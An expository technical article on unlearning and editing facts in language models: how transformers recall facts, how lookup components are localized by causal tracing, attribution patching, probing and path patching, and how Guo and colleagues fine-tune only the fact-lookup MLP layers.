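# Unlearning facts by fine-tuning only the fact-lookup layers of a language model

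## How a language model recalls a fact

Unlearning means removing certain knowledge from a trained language model without retraining it from scratch. Editing means making the model give a chosen new answer in place of the old one. Developers want both because training on huge amounts of text leaves a model with sensitive data, copyrighted passages and outdated facts. The facts to remove or change form the forget set, and the facts the model must keep form the retain set. For example, if the forget set is the sport each basketball player plays, the retain set includes the sport each baseball player plays. The model should also still write normal English.

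*Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) treats a model trained only on the retain set as the gold standard. Training such a model for every deletion usually takes far too much computation, so most methods instead fine-tune the finished model with a loss that penalizes the old answer. Ordinary fine-tuning may change any weight in the network. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) proposes changing only the layers in which the model looks the fact up. The case for this restriction depends on how a model gets from a question to an answer.

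### The parts of a transformer

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, typically a few dozen. Each layer contains attention heads, which copy information from earlier token positions to later ones, and an MLP layer, the feed-forward part, which processes each position separately. Both add their output to what is already there. For token position $i$ and layer $\ell$:

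$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + \mathrm{attn}_i^{\ell} + \mathrm{mlp}_i^{\ell}$$

This running sum is called the residual stream. Layers can only add to it, so what an early layer writes tends to stay available to every later head and MLP, although a later layer can cancel it by adding its negative.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by a matrix that has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This produces one raw score per token, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

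### MLP layers as key-value memories

MLP layers hold about two-thirds of a transformer's parameters. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, argued that they work as a kind of memory. An MLP layer has two weight matrices, $W_K$ and $W_V$, with a non-linear function $f$ between them. Leaving out bias terms,

$$m = f(W_K x), \qquad \mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i m_i v_i$$

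Each row of $W_K$ is a key. The dot product of the key with $x$ measures how strongly the residual stream matches some pattern, and $f$ turns that match into a coefficient $m_i$. The layer then multiplies the value vector $v_i$ by $m_i$ and adds the result to the stream. People usually call a key, together with its coefficient and value vector, a neuron. The smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has 3,072 neurons in each of its 12 layers. The Gemma and Llama models that Guo and colleagues edited have an extra gate matrix that rescales the coefficients, but the output is still a weighted sum of value vectors.

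*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) shows how a single neuron changes the prediction. If $e_w$ is the vector for token $w$ in the output matrix, then adding the neuron's value vector $v_i$, multiplied by $m_i$, multiplies the unnormalized probability of $w$ by $\exp(m_i \, e_w \cdot v_i)$. The weights fix $e_w \cdot v_i$, so only $m_i$ depends on the text. The value vector therefore holds the content, and the key determines when the neuron adds it.

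The 2020 experiments gave reasons to doubt that one neuron stores one fact, a claim that goes beyond the exact algebra above. Graduate students looked at the text fragments that most strongly triggered each of 160 keys in a 16-layer model, and they found a recognizable pattern for every key (one fired on text about TV shows). But a typical input activated hundreds of neurons per layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top token differed from that of every value vector in it. In the lower ten layers, the value vectors had almost no direct connection to the next word, possibly because early MLP layers write in a form that only later layers can use. That explanation fits the account of recall that follows.

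### From a name to a sport

To complete the prompt "Fact: LeBron James plays the sport of" with "basketball", a language model has to combine "LeBron" and "James" (assuming each is one token), retrieve what it has stored about that person, and move the sport to the last position, "of", where it predicts the next token. Researchers call these stages token concatenation, fact lookup and attribute extraction.

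Most of the original evidence comes from two investigations. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied a wide range of facts in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They used about 1,200 queries each for a 48-layer version of GPT-2 and for GPT-J, an open 6-billion-parameter model. In *Fact Finding*, a series of posts from Google DeepMind, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) studied a single kind of fact in much more depth. They examined how the open model Pythia 2.8B recalls which of three sports an athlete plays, using 1,500 athletes. Each prompt had the same form as the LeBron James one and followed a worked example about golf.

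Token concatenation happens in layers 0 and 1 of Pythia. Attention heads copy the vector for "LeBron" to the position of "James" and put it in a different subspace, so that Duncan the first name remains distinguishable from Duncan the surname. To test this, the Google DeepMind team took the part of the network that processes the name and replaced the output of its attention heads from layer 2 onwards with the average value. Accuracy fell only slightly, so the name tokens must have been combined before layer 2. For two-token names, the team could replace the whole concatenation stage with a sum of two table entries, one per token, with a modest drop in accuracy.

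MLP layers 2 to 6 then do the lookup. The team measured this with a probe, a simple classifier that here predicts the athlete's sport from the model's internal activations. Using the residual stream at the last name token, the probe was about 90% accurate by layer 6, and its accuracy had largely levelled off by layer 8. LeBron James is probably an easy case, because hardly anyone else is named LeBron and the token's embedding may already carry some of the answer. "Michael Jordan" is harder, because neither name identifies him on its own.

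The lookup also happens before the model processes the question. Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so the position of "James" has no access to the words "plays the sport of". When the model was given bare names with no other text, the sport could still be read from its activations, with a small loss in accuracy. So "basketball" is already in the residual stream at "James" when the model processes the rest of the prompt, presumably along with his team and nationality.

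Geva and colleagues found the same kind of enrichment for facts in general. They translated the vector at the last subject token into the vocabulary words it most resembles. For the quarterback Joe Montana, GPT-J's list included "football", "NFL" and "quarterback". Across subjects, the share of the top 50 words that also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject rose through the layers to nearly 50%. They acknowledge that this translation is only approximate, especially in early layers. They got better evidence by zeroing the output of ten consecutive early MLP layers in GPT-2, which cut that share by about 88%. Doing the same to attention cut it by less than 30%.

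Attribute extraction happens at the final token, "of". In Geva and colleagues' experiments, blocking attention from the final position to the subject in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words reduced it by 35–45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. So the final position first receives the relation from the other words, then extracts the matching attribute from the subject. In 68.2% of GPT-2's queries, the output of at least one attention layer had the correct answer as its top word, compared with 31.3% for MLP layers. The attention heads select the answer from many candidates, since it ranked around 1,000th on average among the words in the subject's representation just before extraction.

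In Pythia, a single attention head, number 20 in layer 16, is largely responsible for retrieving an athlete's sport from the name position. When the Google DeepMind team replaced everything from layer 16 onwards at that position with a linear readout built from the head's weights, accuracy at picking the sport fell from 100% to 98%.

*Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) found that Pythia 2.8B extracts facts through several mechanisms whose effects add up. On a prompt like the LeBron James one, "relation heads" attend to "plays the sport of" and raise the scores of many sports, whoever the athlete is. "Subject heads" attend to the name and raise the scores of things associated with him. Other heads do some of both, and later MLP layers also raise the scores of sports in general. "Basketball" gets the highest score because all of these mechanisms raise it. Subject heads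 can also extract irrelevant attributes. On a prompt about which country Michael Jordan is from, one of them still extracts "basketball". This matters for unlearning because a stored attribute is available even to heads that have nothing to do with the question.

### How well the three stages hold up

Attention heads sometimes encode facts in their own weights, so it is slightly too simple to say that MLPs store facts and attention fetches them. Geva and colleagues found that in 30.2% of the extraction events in GPT-2, and 39.3% in GPT-J, the weights of some attention head encoded the link from subject to attribute. For those facts, the MLP layers may not be the only source, and a method that trains only MLPs could leave another source intact.

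Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, tested 2,000 facts in each of two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They froze the subject's representation after a given layer and checked whether the model could still answer. On average, the subject needed no further processing after about layer 5 in Llama and layer 8 in Qwen, which agrees with the older studies. But no single layer did the lookup, and the layers a fact required were often not adjacent.

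They also found a second, deeper set of layers that could produce the same answer for about 80% of the facts. These backup paths ended around layer 14 in Llama and layer 18 in Qwen. Hochman and colleagues point out that it's unclear whether the models ever use these paths when nobody intervenes. If they do, disabling the early lookup might just shift recall to later layers. Recall also varies between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that most Qwen models rely on early attention for recall.

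### What the neurons did not reveal

Nanda and colleagues hoped to explain the lookup neuron by neuron, and they consider themselves to have mostly failed. They wanted to understand how the model performs the logical AND that lookup requires. The model has to use the first and last names together, because the fact that Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both play basketball doesn't imply that someone named Michael Duncan does.

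A single neuron can compute an AND. If $f$ is the ReLU function, which sets negative numbers to zero, then $\mathrm{ReLU}(\text{is-Michael} + \text{is-Jordan} - 1)$ equals 1 when both tokens are present and 0 otherwise. So the simplest hypothesis was that many neurons each do this for a batch of athletes, working in parallel and going straight from the name to every known fact about the person. The Google DeepMind team's experiments ruled this out:

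- Cutting the connections between the MLP layers hurt performance, especially the connections leading out of layer 2. The layers build on each other's results.
- The team took nine facts that the model had about Michael Jordan and measured how much each neuron mattered for each fact. The correlations between facts were very low, apart from one pair of facts that were both years.

Another hypothesis was that the early layers scramble each name into a nearly unique code, like a hash function, and the later layers map the codes to sports. If the early layers only scrambled names, a probe for the sport should find nothing during the scrambling and then suddenly succeed. But the probe's accuracy rose fairly smoothly, with a noticeable step between layers 4 and 5. The early layers may well do some scrambling and some lookup, but the team found this extremely hard to test.

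Researchers found one neuron with a partly understandable role, neuron 6045 in layer 5. It responded more to baseball players than to other athletes, and replacing its output with an average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. It also fired on the word "External" in Wikipedia's "External Links" headings.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) has since argued that neurons are a more useful unit of analysis than many researchers had come to believe, but it doesn't explain how the athlete lookup works. Researchers who want to unlearn a fact can therefore identify with some confidence the layers where it enters the residual stream, but they don't know which neurons are responsible. The low correlations between facts about Michael Jordan are mildly encouraging, since they suggest that training could remove the model's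 knowledge of his sport without destroying its knowledge of his draft year, even though the same layers supply both.

### The proposal

Suppose someone wants a model to forget that LeBron James plays basketball. Changing the heads that carry the sport from "James" to "of" will stop the original prompt from working. But "basketball" is still in the residual stream at his name, where different heads might retrieve it for a multiple-choice question, and a little retraining might repair the original heads. Guo and colleagues therefore propose changing the stage that supplies the sport. They identify the MLP layers where it first becomes readable (layers 2 to 7 in Gemma-7B, for example) and train only those layers, so that the sport never enters the residual stream and later layers cannot extract it.

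## Two ways to find the components behind a fact

Training only the fact-lookup layers requires knowing which layers they are. Guo and colleagues compare two families of methods for finding them. Output tracing, a term they coined, scores each component by how much it changes the model's final answer. Fact-lookup localization uses earlier findings about recall to look for the components that add the fact to the residual stream.

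### What a localization is

Guo and colleagues treat the model as a graph with a set of components $C$. They divide it finely. Each attention head has four weight matrices (query, key, value and output), which determine where the head looks and what it copies, and each matrix is a separate component. So are the input, gate and output matrices of each MLP layer. A localization method gives every component $c$ a score $S(c)$ for its importance to a task. The localization is the set of components that score above a threshold:

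$$C_\tau = \{c \in C : |S(c)| > \tau\}$$

Because of the absolute value, a component that pushes the model away from the right answer counts as much as one that pushes equally strongly towards it. Training can then change only the weights of the components in $C_\tau$. If the set contains every component, this is ordinary fine-tuning.

Guo and colleagues choose $\tau$ so that the output-tracing set, the fact-lookup set and a randomly drawn set all contain the same number of parameters. A larger set gives training more ways to remove the fact and more ways to damage everything else, so a comparison between sets of different sizes would be hard to interpret. Guo and colleagues presumably matched the other two sets to the size of the fact-lookup set, since they derived that one by hand and could adjust the others.

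The definition leaves open where the scores come from, and the two families differ only in that.

### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced causal tracing in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). The idea is to hide the subject from the model, give back one piece of the original computation, and see how much of the answer returns. For the LeBron James prompt, it takes three runs:

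1. **Clean run.** The model reads "Fact: LeBron James plays the sport of". The experimenter stores every activation and the probability of "basketball".
2. **Corrupted run.** The experimenter adds random noise to the embeddings of "LeBron" and "James", with a standard deviation three times that of ordinary token embeddings. The model loses track of who the athlete is, and the probability of "basketball" falls.
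3. **Restored run.** The noise stays, but the experimenter overwrites one component's output at one token position with its value from the clean run. The model computes everything after that point as usual.

The component's score is its indirect effect, averaged over many prompts:

$$\mathrm{IE}(c) = P_{\text{restored } c}(\text{basketball}) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(\text{basketball})$$

Meng and colleagues tried this on 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, already predicted correctly. The right answer had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean run and 8.47% in the corrupted run. Restoring MLP outputs at the last subject token raised it to 15.0% when the restored layers were centred on layer 17. Restoring attention outputs helped much less at that token, but raised the probability to 16.5% at the last word of the prompt, around layer 32. So causal tracing gives high scores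 at two sites, one where MLPs process the subject and one where attention moves the answer to the end of the prompt. Meng and colleagues considered the later site unsurprising and based their editing method on the earlier one.

Meng and colleagues obtained these figures by restoring the outputs of ten consecutive MLP layers at a time, because restoring a single layer's output generally had a negligible effect. They assigned each result to the layer near the middle of the window, so a layer's score partly reflects what its neighbours do.

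Nanda points out in *Attribution Patching* that restoring an activation tests whether it is sufficient to recover the answer. If the answer requires two activations, restoring only one of them does nothing. Fact lookup may well work like this, since the lookup layers in Pythia build on each other's results. Tracing one component at a time could then give every lookup layer a low score, even if the model can't recall the fact without them.

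The noise causes a different problem by destroying more information than the fact under study. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, showed this with prompts like "The organization estimates that 40-", which GPT-2 usually completes with another number. Feeding a noised input to one attention head lowered the probability of getting any number from 88.1% to 82.5%, while feeding it a different number left the probability at 88.0%. They suspect that the head helps the model recognize that it is reading a number, whatever the number is. Similarly, noise on "LeBron James" hides both which athlete he is and that he is a person, so causal tracing can identify components as important even if they have nothing to do with basketball.

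Zhang and Nanda (2024) report in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* that the technique has many variants, with little consensus on how to corrupt the input or measure the result. Causal tracing is still a common way to choose layers for unlearning. In *ZeroUnlearn*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced 1,000 of Meng and colleagues' prompts through Llama and Qwen models and edited the MLP layers where the effects were concentrated.

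### Attribution patching

Causal tracing needs a separate run of the model for each component on each prompt. Nanda estimates that testing every attention head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL this way takes about 30,000 times as much compute as an approximation he calls attribution patching.

Attribution patching usually compares two real prompts, such as a clean one that names LeBron James and a corrupted one that names a baseball player instead. The experimenter also chooses a number $m$ that summarizes the output, often the logit of "basketball" minus the logit of "baseball". This difference is a good choice because it isn't changed by components that raise the logits of all sports equally, such as the relation heads in Pythia.

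The model runs once on each prompt. The experimenter then performs one backward pass on the corrupted prompt, which is the calculation that training uses to obtain gradients. Here the gradients are for the activations instead of the weights. If $a_c$ is the activation that component $c$ produces, its score is

$$S_{\mathrm{AP}}(c) = \left(a_c^{\text{clean}} - a_c^{\text{corrupted}}\right) \cdot \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_c}\right|_{\text{corrupted}}$$

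The first factor is how far restoring the component would move its activation. The second is how fast $m$ changes as the activation begins to move. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score every component in the model.

The price is that the formula assumes $m$ keeps changing at the same rate all the way. Writing $\delta$ for the change in the activation, the true effect of restoring it is

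$$m(a_c + \delta) - m(a_c) = \nabla m \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta + \dots$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. Attribution patching keeps only the first term.

Guo and colleagues describe the method as a "fast and acceptably accurate approximation" of causal tracing, but later tests suggest it is less accurate than that on factual prompts. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared it with exact patching on the five components with the largest true effects. The average error, as a share of the range of true effects, was 53% in Llama-3.1-8B and 61% in Gemma-2-9B, which is one of the models Guo and colleagues edited. On a task where the model has to work out which of two people received something, the error in Llama was only 20%. The factual test used a random token as the corruption, which may be harsher than swapping one athlete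 for another. Adding the second-order term reduced the factual errors only to about 50% and 57%, so much of the error must come from higher-order terms.

In other tests, the errors were uneven. Nanda found that in a small GPT-2 model, attribution patching agreed well with exact patching for attention heads and most layer outputs, but poorly for the residual stream and the first MLP layer. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) scored the connections between components and found only a weak correlation with exact patching ($R^2 = 0.27$). According to *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026), four components accounted for 80% of the error on GPT-2.

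Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, identified two ways in which the method misses important components:

- An attention head may already be looking almost entirely at one token. A small change to its query or key then has almost no effect, so the gradient is near zero, but a full swap could redirect the head completely. Guo and colleagues score query and key matrices separately, so this affects their setting.
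- A component can raise the answer's score directly and lower it by a similar amount through later layers. The two effects nearly cancel, and a small error in estimating one of them can make the total appear far smaller than it is.

Localization depends only on which components clear the threshold, so errors in the order of effects matter more than errors in their size. The evidence for attribution patching is better on order. Zhang and Wang found that it had a rank correlation of 0.72 with exact patching on factual prompts in Gemma-2-2B, although the correlation was as low as 0.35 in a small Pythia model. Attribution patching therefore probably gets the broad ranking right but makes mistakes near the threshold. In GPT-2, for example, it ranked the head with the seventh-largest effect on one task 27th. If edits based on attribution patching turn out badly, the approximation may be partly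 responsible. This can't explain bad edits based on causal tracing, which performs the interventions.

### Probing for the sport

For the athletes, Guo and colleagues found the lookup layers without looking at the model's answers. They repeated a central measurement from the Pythia study on Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, using 1,567 athletes who play basketball, baseball or football. At each layer, they trained a logistic-regression probe to predict the athlete's sport from the model's activations. If $x^{\ell}$ is the activation vector after layer $\ell$, a probe of this kind assigns sport $k$ the probability

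$$P(k \mid x^{\ell}) = \frac{\exp(w_k^{\ell} \cdot x^{\ell} + b_k^{\ell})}{\sum_j \exp(w_j^{\ell} \cdot x^{\ell} + b_j^{\ell})}$$

Training the probe changes only $w$ and $b$, not the language model. The probe is deliberately simple, so it can succeed only if the sport corresponds to directions in the activations that a weighted sum can pick out.

A probe at layer 20 can have high accuracy even if information about the sport first appeared at layer 5, so Guo and colleagues looked for the layers where accuracy climbs steeply. These were layers 2 to 7 in Gemma-7B and layers 2 to 8 in both Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, close to layers 2 to 6 in Pythia. The MLPs in those layers make up the fact-lookup localization for sports. Under the formal definition, they have a score of 1 and all other components have a score of 0.

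The advantage of this procedure over output tracing is that it doesn't select components that turn the sport into an answer merely because they have a large effect on the output. However, a probe provides only correlational evidence. It can show that the sport is readable at some layer, but the model might use a different copy of the information, or one in a form that the probe can't read. The evidence that the early MLPs supply the sport comes from the earlier experiments in Pythia, GPT-2 and GPT-J, where researchers removed parts of the computation and measured what was lost.

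The boundaries are also a matter of judgement, because accuracy curves rarely have sharp corners. Someone else might start the range a layer later or end it a layer earlier, but this probably doesn't matter much if most of the lookup happens in the middle.

### Path patching for other facts

Probes need a small, fixed set of possible answers, so they can't be used on CounterFact, a dataset that Meng and colleagues built from many kinds of facts, such as the Space Needle being in Seattle. Guo and colleagues kept the facts for which the model gave the right answer a probability above 50%, and used path patching to search for the lookup components.

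Path patching changes what one component receives from another and leaves every other connection alone. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, generalized the technique from earlier work and explain it with a tiny network. The network has two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, each of which adds its output to a running sum:

$$A = f_0(x) + x, \qquad y = f_1(A) + A$$

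The input reaches the output by four routes. Giving each route its own copy of $x$ makes them visible:

$$y = f_1\big(f_0(x_3) + x_2\big) + f_0(x_1) + x_0$$

In a normal run, all four copies are the same. Suppose that $f_0$ looks up a fact and $f_1$ extracts it. Replacing only $x_1$ with a corrupted input gives the direct effect of $f_0$ on the output. Replacing only $x_3$ gives the effect of $f_0$ through $f_1$, called a mediated effect. Replacing both gives the total effect. The direct and mediated effects add up exactly to the total in this network, but only roughly in a real transformer, which has many layers and a normalization step before each one.

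Guo and colleagues applied this in two steps, working backwards from the output:

1. They patched the direct path from each attention head and MLP to the output, and measured the change in the logit difference between the right answer and a wrong one. Components with a large direct effect either move the fact to the last token or turn it into an answer there. Guo and colleagues call them the extraction mechanism.
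2. They patched the paths from each MLP to the extraction mechanism and measured the logit difference again. An MLP has a large effect here if it supplies something that the extraction mechanism uses. They put the MLPs that changed the logit difference by more than 0.02 in the fact-lookup set.

Working backwards is a common way to map a circuit, and *The Same But Different* (2024) describes it in a comparison of language models trained in different languages. The cut-off of 0.02 is low. If it is in raw logits, it corresponds to a change of about 2% in the odds of the right answer against the wrong one. That would fit the view that many layers share the lookup, each contributing a little.

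The resulting sets are large. For 16 CounterFact facts, Guo and colleagues count about 1.13 billion parameters in the lookup set. The extraction mechanism has another 1.03 billion in MLPs and 27 million in attention heads. "Localized" here means confined to certain parts of the network, which still contain far more parameters than 16 facts could need.

The same set of components also has to serve for all the facts. The effects looked similar whether Guo and colleagues averaged over the first 16 facts or all 64, which suggests that the average is stable, but individual facts could still depend on different layers. They acknowledge elsewhere that CounterFact facts can reside in different parts of the model, and Hochman and colleagues later found that the necessary layers vary and are often not adjacent.

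Corrupting one path at a time also has a weakness, the opposite of causal tracing's. If either A or B is enough to produce the answer, corrupting only one changes nothing, so both look unimportant. Hochman and colleagues found backup paths, which makes this a practical concern. An MLP that takes over only when the early layers fail would score near zero, and training would leave it unchanged.

### Total effects and mediated effects

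Guo and colleagues define output tracing as measuring the effects of components on "only the output". They say fact-lookup localization focuses on how ablations (removing or replacing parts of the computation) affect the intermediate representations used in recall. Neither of their procedures quite fits this description. The probes examine an intermediate representation without any ablation, while both steps of path patching use ablation but end by measuring the final logits.

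For CounterFact, both methods look at the output, but one measures total effects and the other measures mediated effects. If a lookup MLP and an extraction head both help to produce "Seattle", corrupting either one lowers the score of "Seattle", so both have a large total effect. Causal tracing and attribution patching give each component a single number, which can't distinguish their roles. Path patching can distinguish them because it separates the head's direct effect on the logits from the MLP's effect through the head.

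Output tracing can therefore also detect lookup. An MLP with a large mediated effect should normally have a large total effect too, unless its other paths cancel it. But all the sets have the same number of parameters, so every extraction component that ranks above a lookup MLP takes up space the MLP could have had. Guo and colleagues expect extraction components to rank higher, because many facts share them while lookup is more spread out.

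Causal tracing can also measure mediated effects. In 2022, Meng and colleagues restored the residual stream at the last subject token in some layer but froze the MLPs at that token in their corrupted state, so that the restored information could reach the output only by other routes. Restoring the lowest layers then had almost no effect, while restoring higher layers worked about as well as without the freezing. They saw no such transition when they froze attention instead. The middle MLPs must therefore do something essential between the low layers and the high ones, which is roughly what Guo and colleagues conclude from path patching. A researcher with only causal tracing could have picked lookup MLPs by adding this step.

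This makes the proposal less dependent on a particular technique than the names of the two families suggest. The claim being tested is that editing works better on components that supply a fact than on components that express it, however they are identified. But the sports and CounterFact experiments identify these components differently, and the two methods could disagree. For example, path patching that follows only the direct connection from an MLP to the extraction heads would miss an early MLP whose output matters only to later MLPs, while a probe might show a steep rise at that same layer. If an edit works on athletes but fails on CounterFact, it will be hard to tell whether the difference comes from the facts or from the localization method.

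### The attention heads left out

In Pythia, attention heads from layer 2 onwards hardly mattered for processing the athlete's name, which was a good reason to attribute the lookup to the MLPs alone. In the larger models that Guo and colleagues studied, some attention heads past layer 2 did affect how well the sport could be read from the activations, and they acknowledge that these heads could be important for lookup. They still excluded the heads, because the heads might be doing something else, such as joining the parts of a name, and because earlier studies had found MLPs to be the main source of the added information. The restriction to MLPs is therefore partly an assumption, since those studies used other models and the attention heads in the larger models behaved differently.

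Meng and colleagues had found the same ambiguity. In GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, attention at the last subject token mattered more in the first layers than it did in GPT-2. They suggested that attention weights might play a larger role in storing facts in these models. They also suggested that attention could instead be gathering the parts of a name, which a model with fewer layers has to do within just one or two of them.

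The two explanations have different consequences for unlearning. If the heads only join "LeBron" to "James", leaving them alone is the right choice, because the model needs to recognize his name to recall any other fact about him. If the heads also carry some of the link between LeBron James and basketball, training only the MLPs might still work by teaching them to cancel what the heads write, but that part of the link would remain in the heads' weights.

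## Training only the selected components

After choosing a localization, Guo and colleagues edit the model by ordinary fine-tuning, but update only the weights in the chosen set. They compute the loss on the whole model's output.

### The editing loss

To make the model answer "baseball" for LeBron James, training minimizes a sum of three terms:

$$L = \lambda_1 L_{\text{injection}} + L_{\text{retain}} + L_{\text{SFT}}$$

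Each term is a cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the target token. $L_{\text{injection}}$ is computed on the forget set, with the false answers as targets. $L_{\text{retain}}$ is computed on facts outside the forget set, with their correct answers as targets, so it penalizes a model that starts answering "baseball" for everyone. $L_{\text{SFT}}$ is computed on ordinary text from the Pile, a large public collection, and helps preserve the model's general ability. Guo and colleagues allow each term its own coefficient, but they fixed the last two at 1 and tuned only $\lambda_1$.

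### The unlearning loss

Unlearning has no new answer to train towards, so $L_{\text{forget}}$ replaces $L_{\text{injection}}$. The simplest choice is gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training by minimizing $\log p$, where $p$ is the probability of "basketball". Guo and colleagues instead used $\log(1-p)$, written without the minus sign it needs as a loss that training minimizes. This loss is older than language model unlearning. *Implicit Unlikelihood Training* (2021) describes its use, under the name unlikelihood loss, to stop models from repeating themselves.

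The two losses differ in when they push hardest. If $z$ is the logit of "basketball", then

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z}\log p = 1-p, \qquad \frac{\partial}{\partial z}\big[-\log(1-p)\big] = p$$

When the model assigns "basketball" a probability $p$ of 99%, gradient ascent pushes its logit down with a strength of only 0.01, compared with 0.99 for the loss $-\log(1-p)$. At 1%, the strengths are reversed. Gradient ascent is therefore weakest while the model still gives the right answer and strongest when the fact is nearly gone. *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models* (Klochkov, 2025) recommends $-\log(1-p)$ for both reasons.

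Gradient ascent also has no natural stopping point, because $\log p$ has no lower bound. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that gradient ascent alone soon made a model produce gibberish, and *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) found that this can happen even with a retain term. According to *Stable Forgetting* (2025), gradient ascent can make the weights of feed-forward layers grow without bound, which would be a particular problem for a method that trains only those layers.

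Guo and colleagues chose their loss because it was more stable and had fewer side effects. They add that gradient ascent more strongly pushes the probability of "basketball", $p$, far below what it would be in a model that had never learned the fact. A model that knew only that LeBron James played one of three sports might give "basketball" a probability of about a third. Their loss still has its minimum at $p = 0$, but it pushes $p$ down less and less as $p$ approaches 0.

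That fading push may make the unlearning easier to reverse, whichever localization is used. Yin, Liu and colleagues (*Crossing the Margin Cliff*, 2026) applied 14 unlearning methods to Llama 3 models of three sizes. In 41 of 42 cases, the unlearned model still favoured the old answers more than a model trained only on the retain set did. They argue that one cause is a loss whose push vanishes as $p$ approaches zero, and $-\log(1-p)$ fits their definition. The editing loss also pushes the old answer's logit down with strength $p$. This shouldn't bias a comparison between localizations, since they all use the same loss.

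The editing loss moves probability from the correct answer to the chosen false one. The unlearning loss spreads it across all other tokens in proportion to their current probabilities, so most of it goes to the next most likely token.

### The tasks

Guo and colleagues trained models on five tasks:

- **Editing athletes.** They picked 16 or 64 athletes at random from the three sports and gave each one of the two wrong sports, with equal probability.
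- **Editing a whole sport.** Every basketball player becomes a golfer, and likewise for baseball and football in separate runs.
- **Unlearning a whole sport.** The model should stop giving the correct sport for every athlete in one sport, with no replacement.
- **Editing CounterFact.** They changed 16 or 64 facts of many kinds to false answers, all at once.
- **Editing CounterFact in sequence.** They changed 64 facts in four batches of 16.

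The first task is the most informative about stored facts. LeBron James's new sport doesn't determine any other athlete's, so the model has to treat each athlete individually. If an edit removes the old facts, retraining the model on some of them shouldn't restore the others. The first version of Guo and colleagues' experiment, from October 2024, was a weaker test because the new sport was golf for all 16 athletes. A model could learn one new answer for the whole group, and correcting it for two athletes might correct it for the rest.

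Editing a whole sport requires much less change. The model can keep its stored facts about who plays basketball and learn a single rule, to output "golf" wherever it would have output "basketball". It may not need to recall the word "golf", because every sports prompt begins with the worked example of Tiger Woods playing golf, and an attention head could copy the word from there. Such a rule could sit in the extraction stage and still work for every athlete. In the October version, Guo and colleagues trained on 80% of the basketball players and tested on the other 20%, which makes sense only if the change generalizes to players outside the training set. They did not split the 16 athletes, since training on some of them should not change the model's answers about the others.

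CounterFact tests whether the method works beyond one relation with three possible answers. The sequential version edits the facts in smaller batches because they may be stored in different parts of the model, and an edit might fit a smaller batch better. However, it uses 100 training iterations in total instead of 50, so any advantage could also come from the extra training.

### The comparison sets

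If fact-lookup training beats training the whole model, the reason might just be that it changes fewer weights, or that it changes MLPs and not attention heads. Guo and colleagues therefore ran the same training on eight other sets:

| Set that training may change | Source of its learning rate |
|---|---|
| Fact-lookup MLPs | Own sweep |
| Causal tracing | Own sweep |
| Whole model | Own sweep |
| Attribution patching | Causal tracing |
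| Random components | Causal tracing |
| Causal tracing, MLPs only | Fact lookup |
| Attribution patching, MLPs only | Fact lookup |
| Random MLPs | Fact lookup |
| All MLPs | Whole model |

The random components control for the number of weights, and the random MLPs also control for the type of component. The MLP-only versions of causal tracing and attribution patching test whether output tracing does badly only because it includes attention heads. Training all the MLPs also trains the lookup layers, but doesn't require knowing where they are. If that worked equally well, searching for the lookup layers would be unnecessary.

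### Settings and tuning

Training lasts 50 iterations, with a batch size of 4 and 16 accumulation steps. Each iteration adds up the gradients of 16 batches before changing any weights, so each update uses 64 examples. If those all come from a forget set of 16 facts, training uses each fact about 200 times. The optimizer is AdamW with no weight decay, and the learning rate falls along a cosine curve. Gemma-2-9B needed an 8-bit version of the optimizer to fit on one GPU. In the sequential task, each group of 16 facts gets 25 iterations.

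Guo and colleagues found that the best learning rate depended heavily on the task and the localization. They tried six rates between $2 \times 10^{-6}$ and $10^{-4}$ and picked the one with the highest total of four numbers:

$$(1 - \text{forget accuracy}) + \text{edit accuracy} + \text{maintain accuracy} + \text{Pile accuracy}$$

Forget accuracy is how often the model still gives the old answer, and edit accuracy is how often it gives the new one. Maintain accuracy is its accuracy on the facts it should keep. The total excludes all robustness tests, so the tuning could not directly favour a set that does well on them.

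They ran this sweep for only three of the nine sets and reused those learning rates for the other six, as the table shows. This is sensible, because each reused rate comes from a set of similar size or make-up. But the results were so sensitive to the learning rate that some of the six were probably trained at a poor one, so their results are weaker evidence than the comparison between fact lookup, causal tracing and the whole model.

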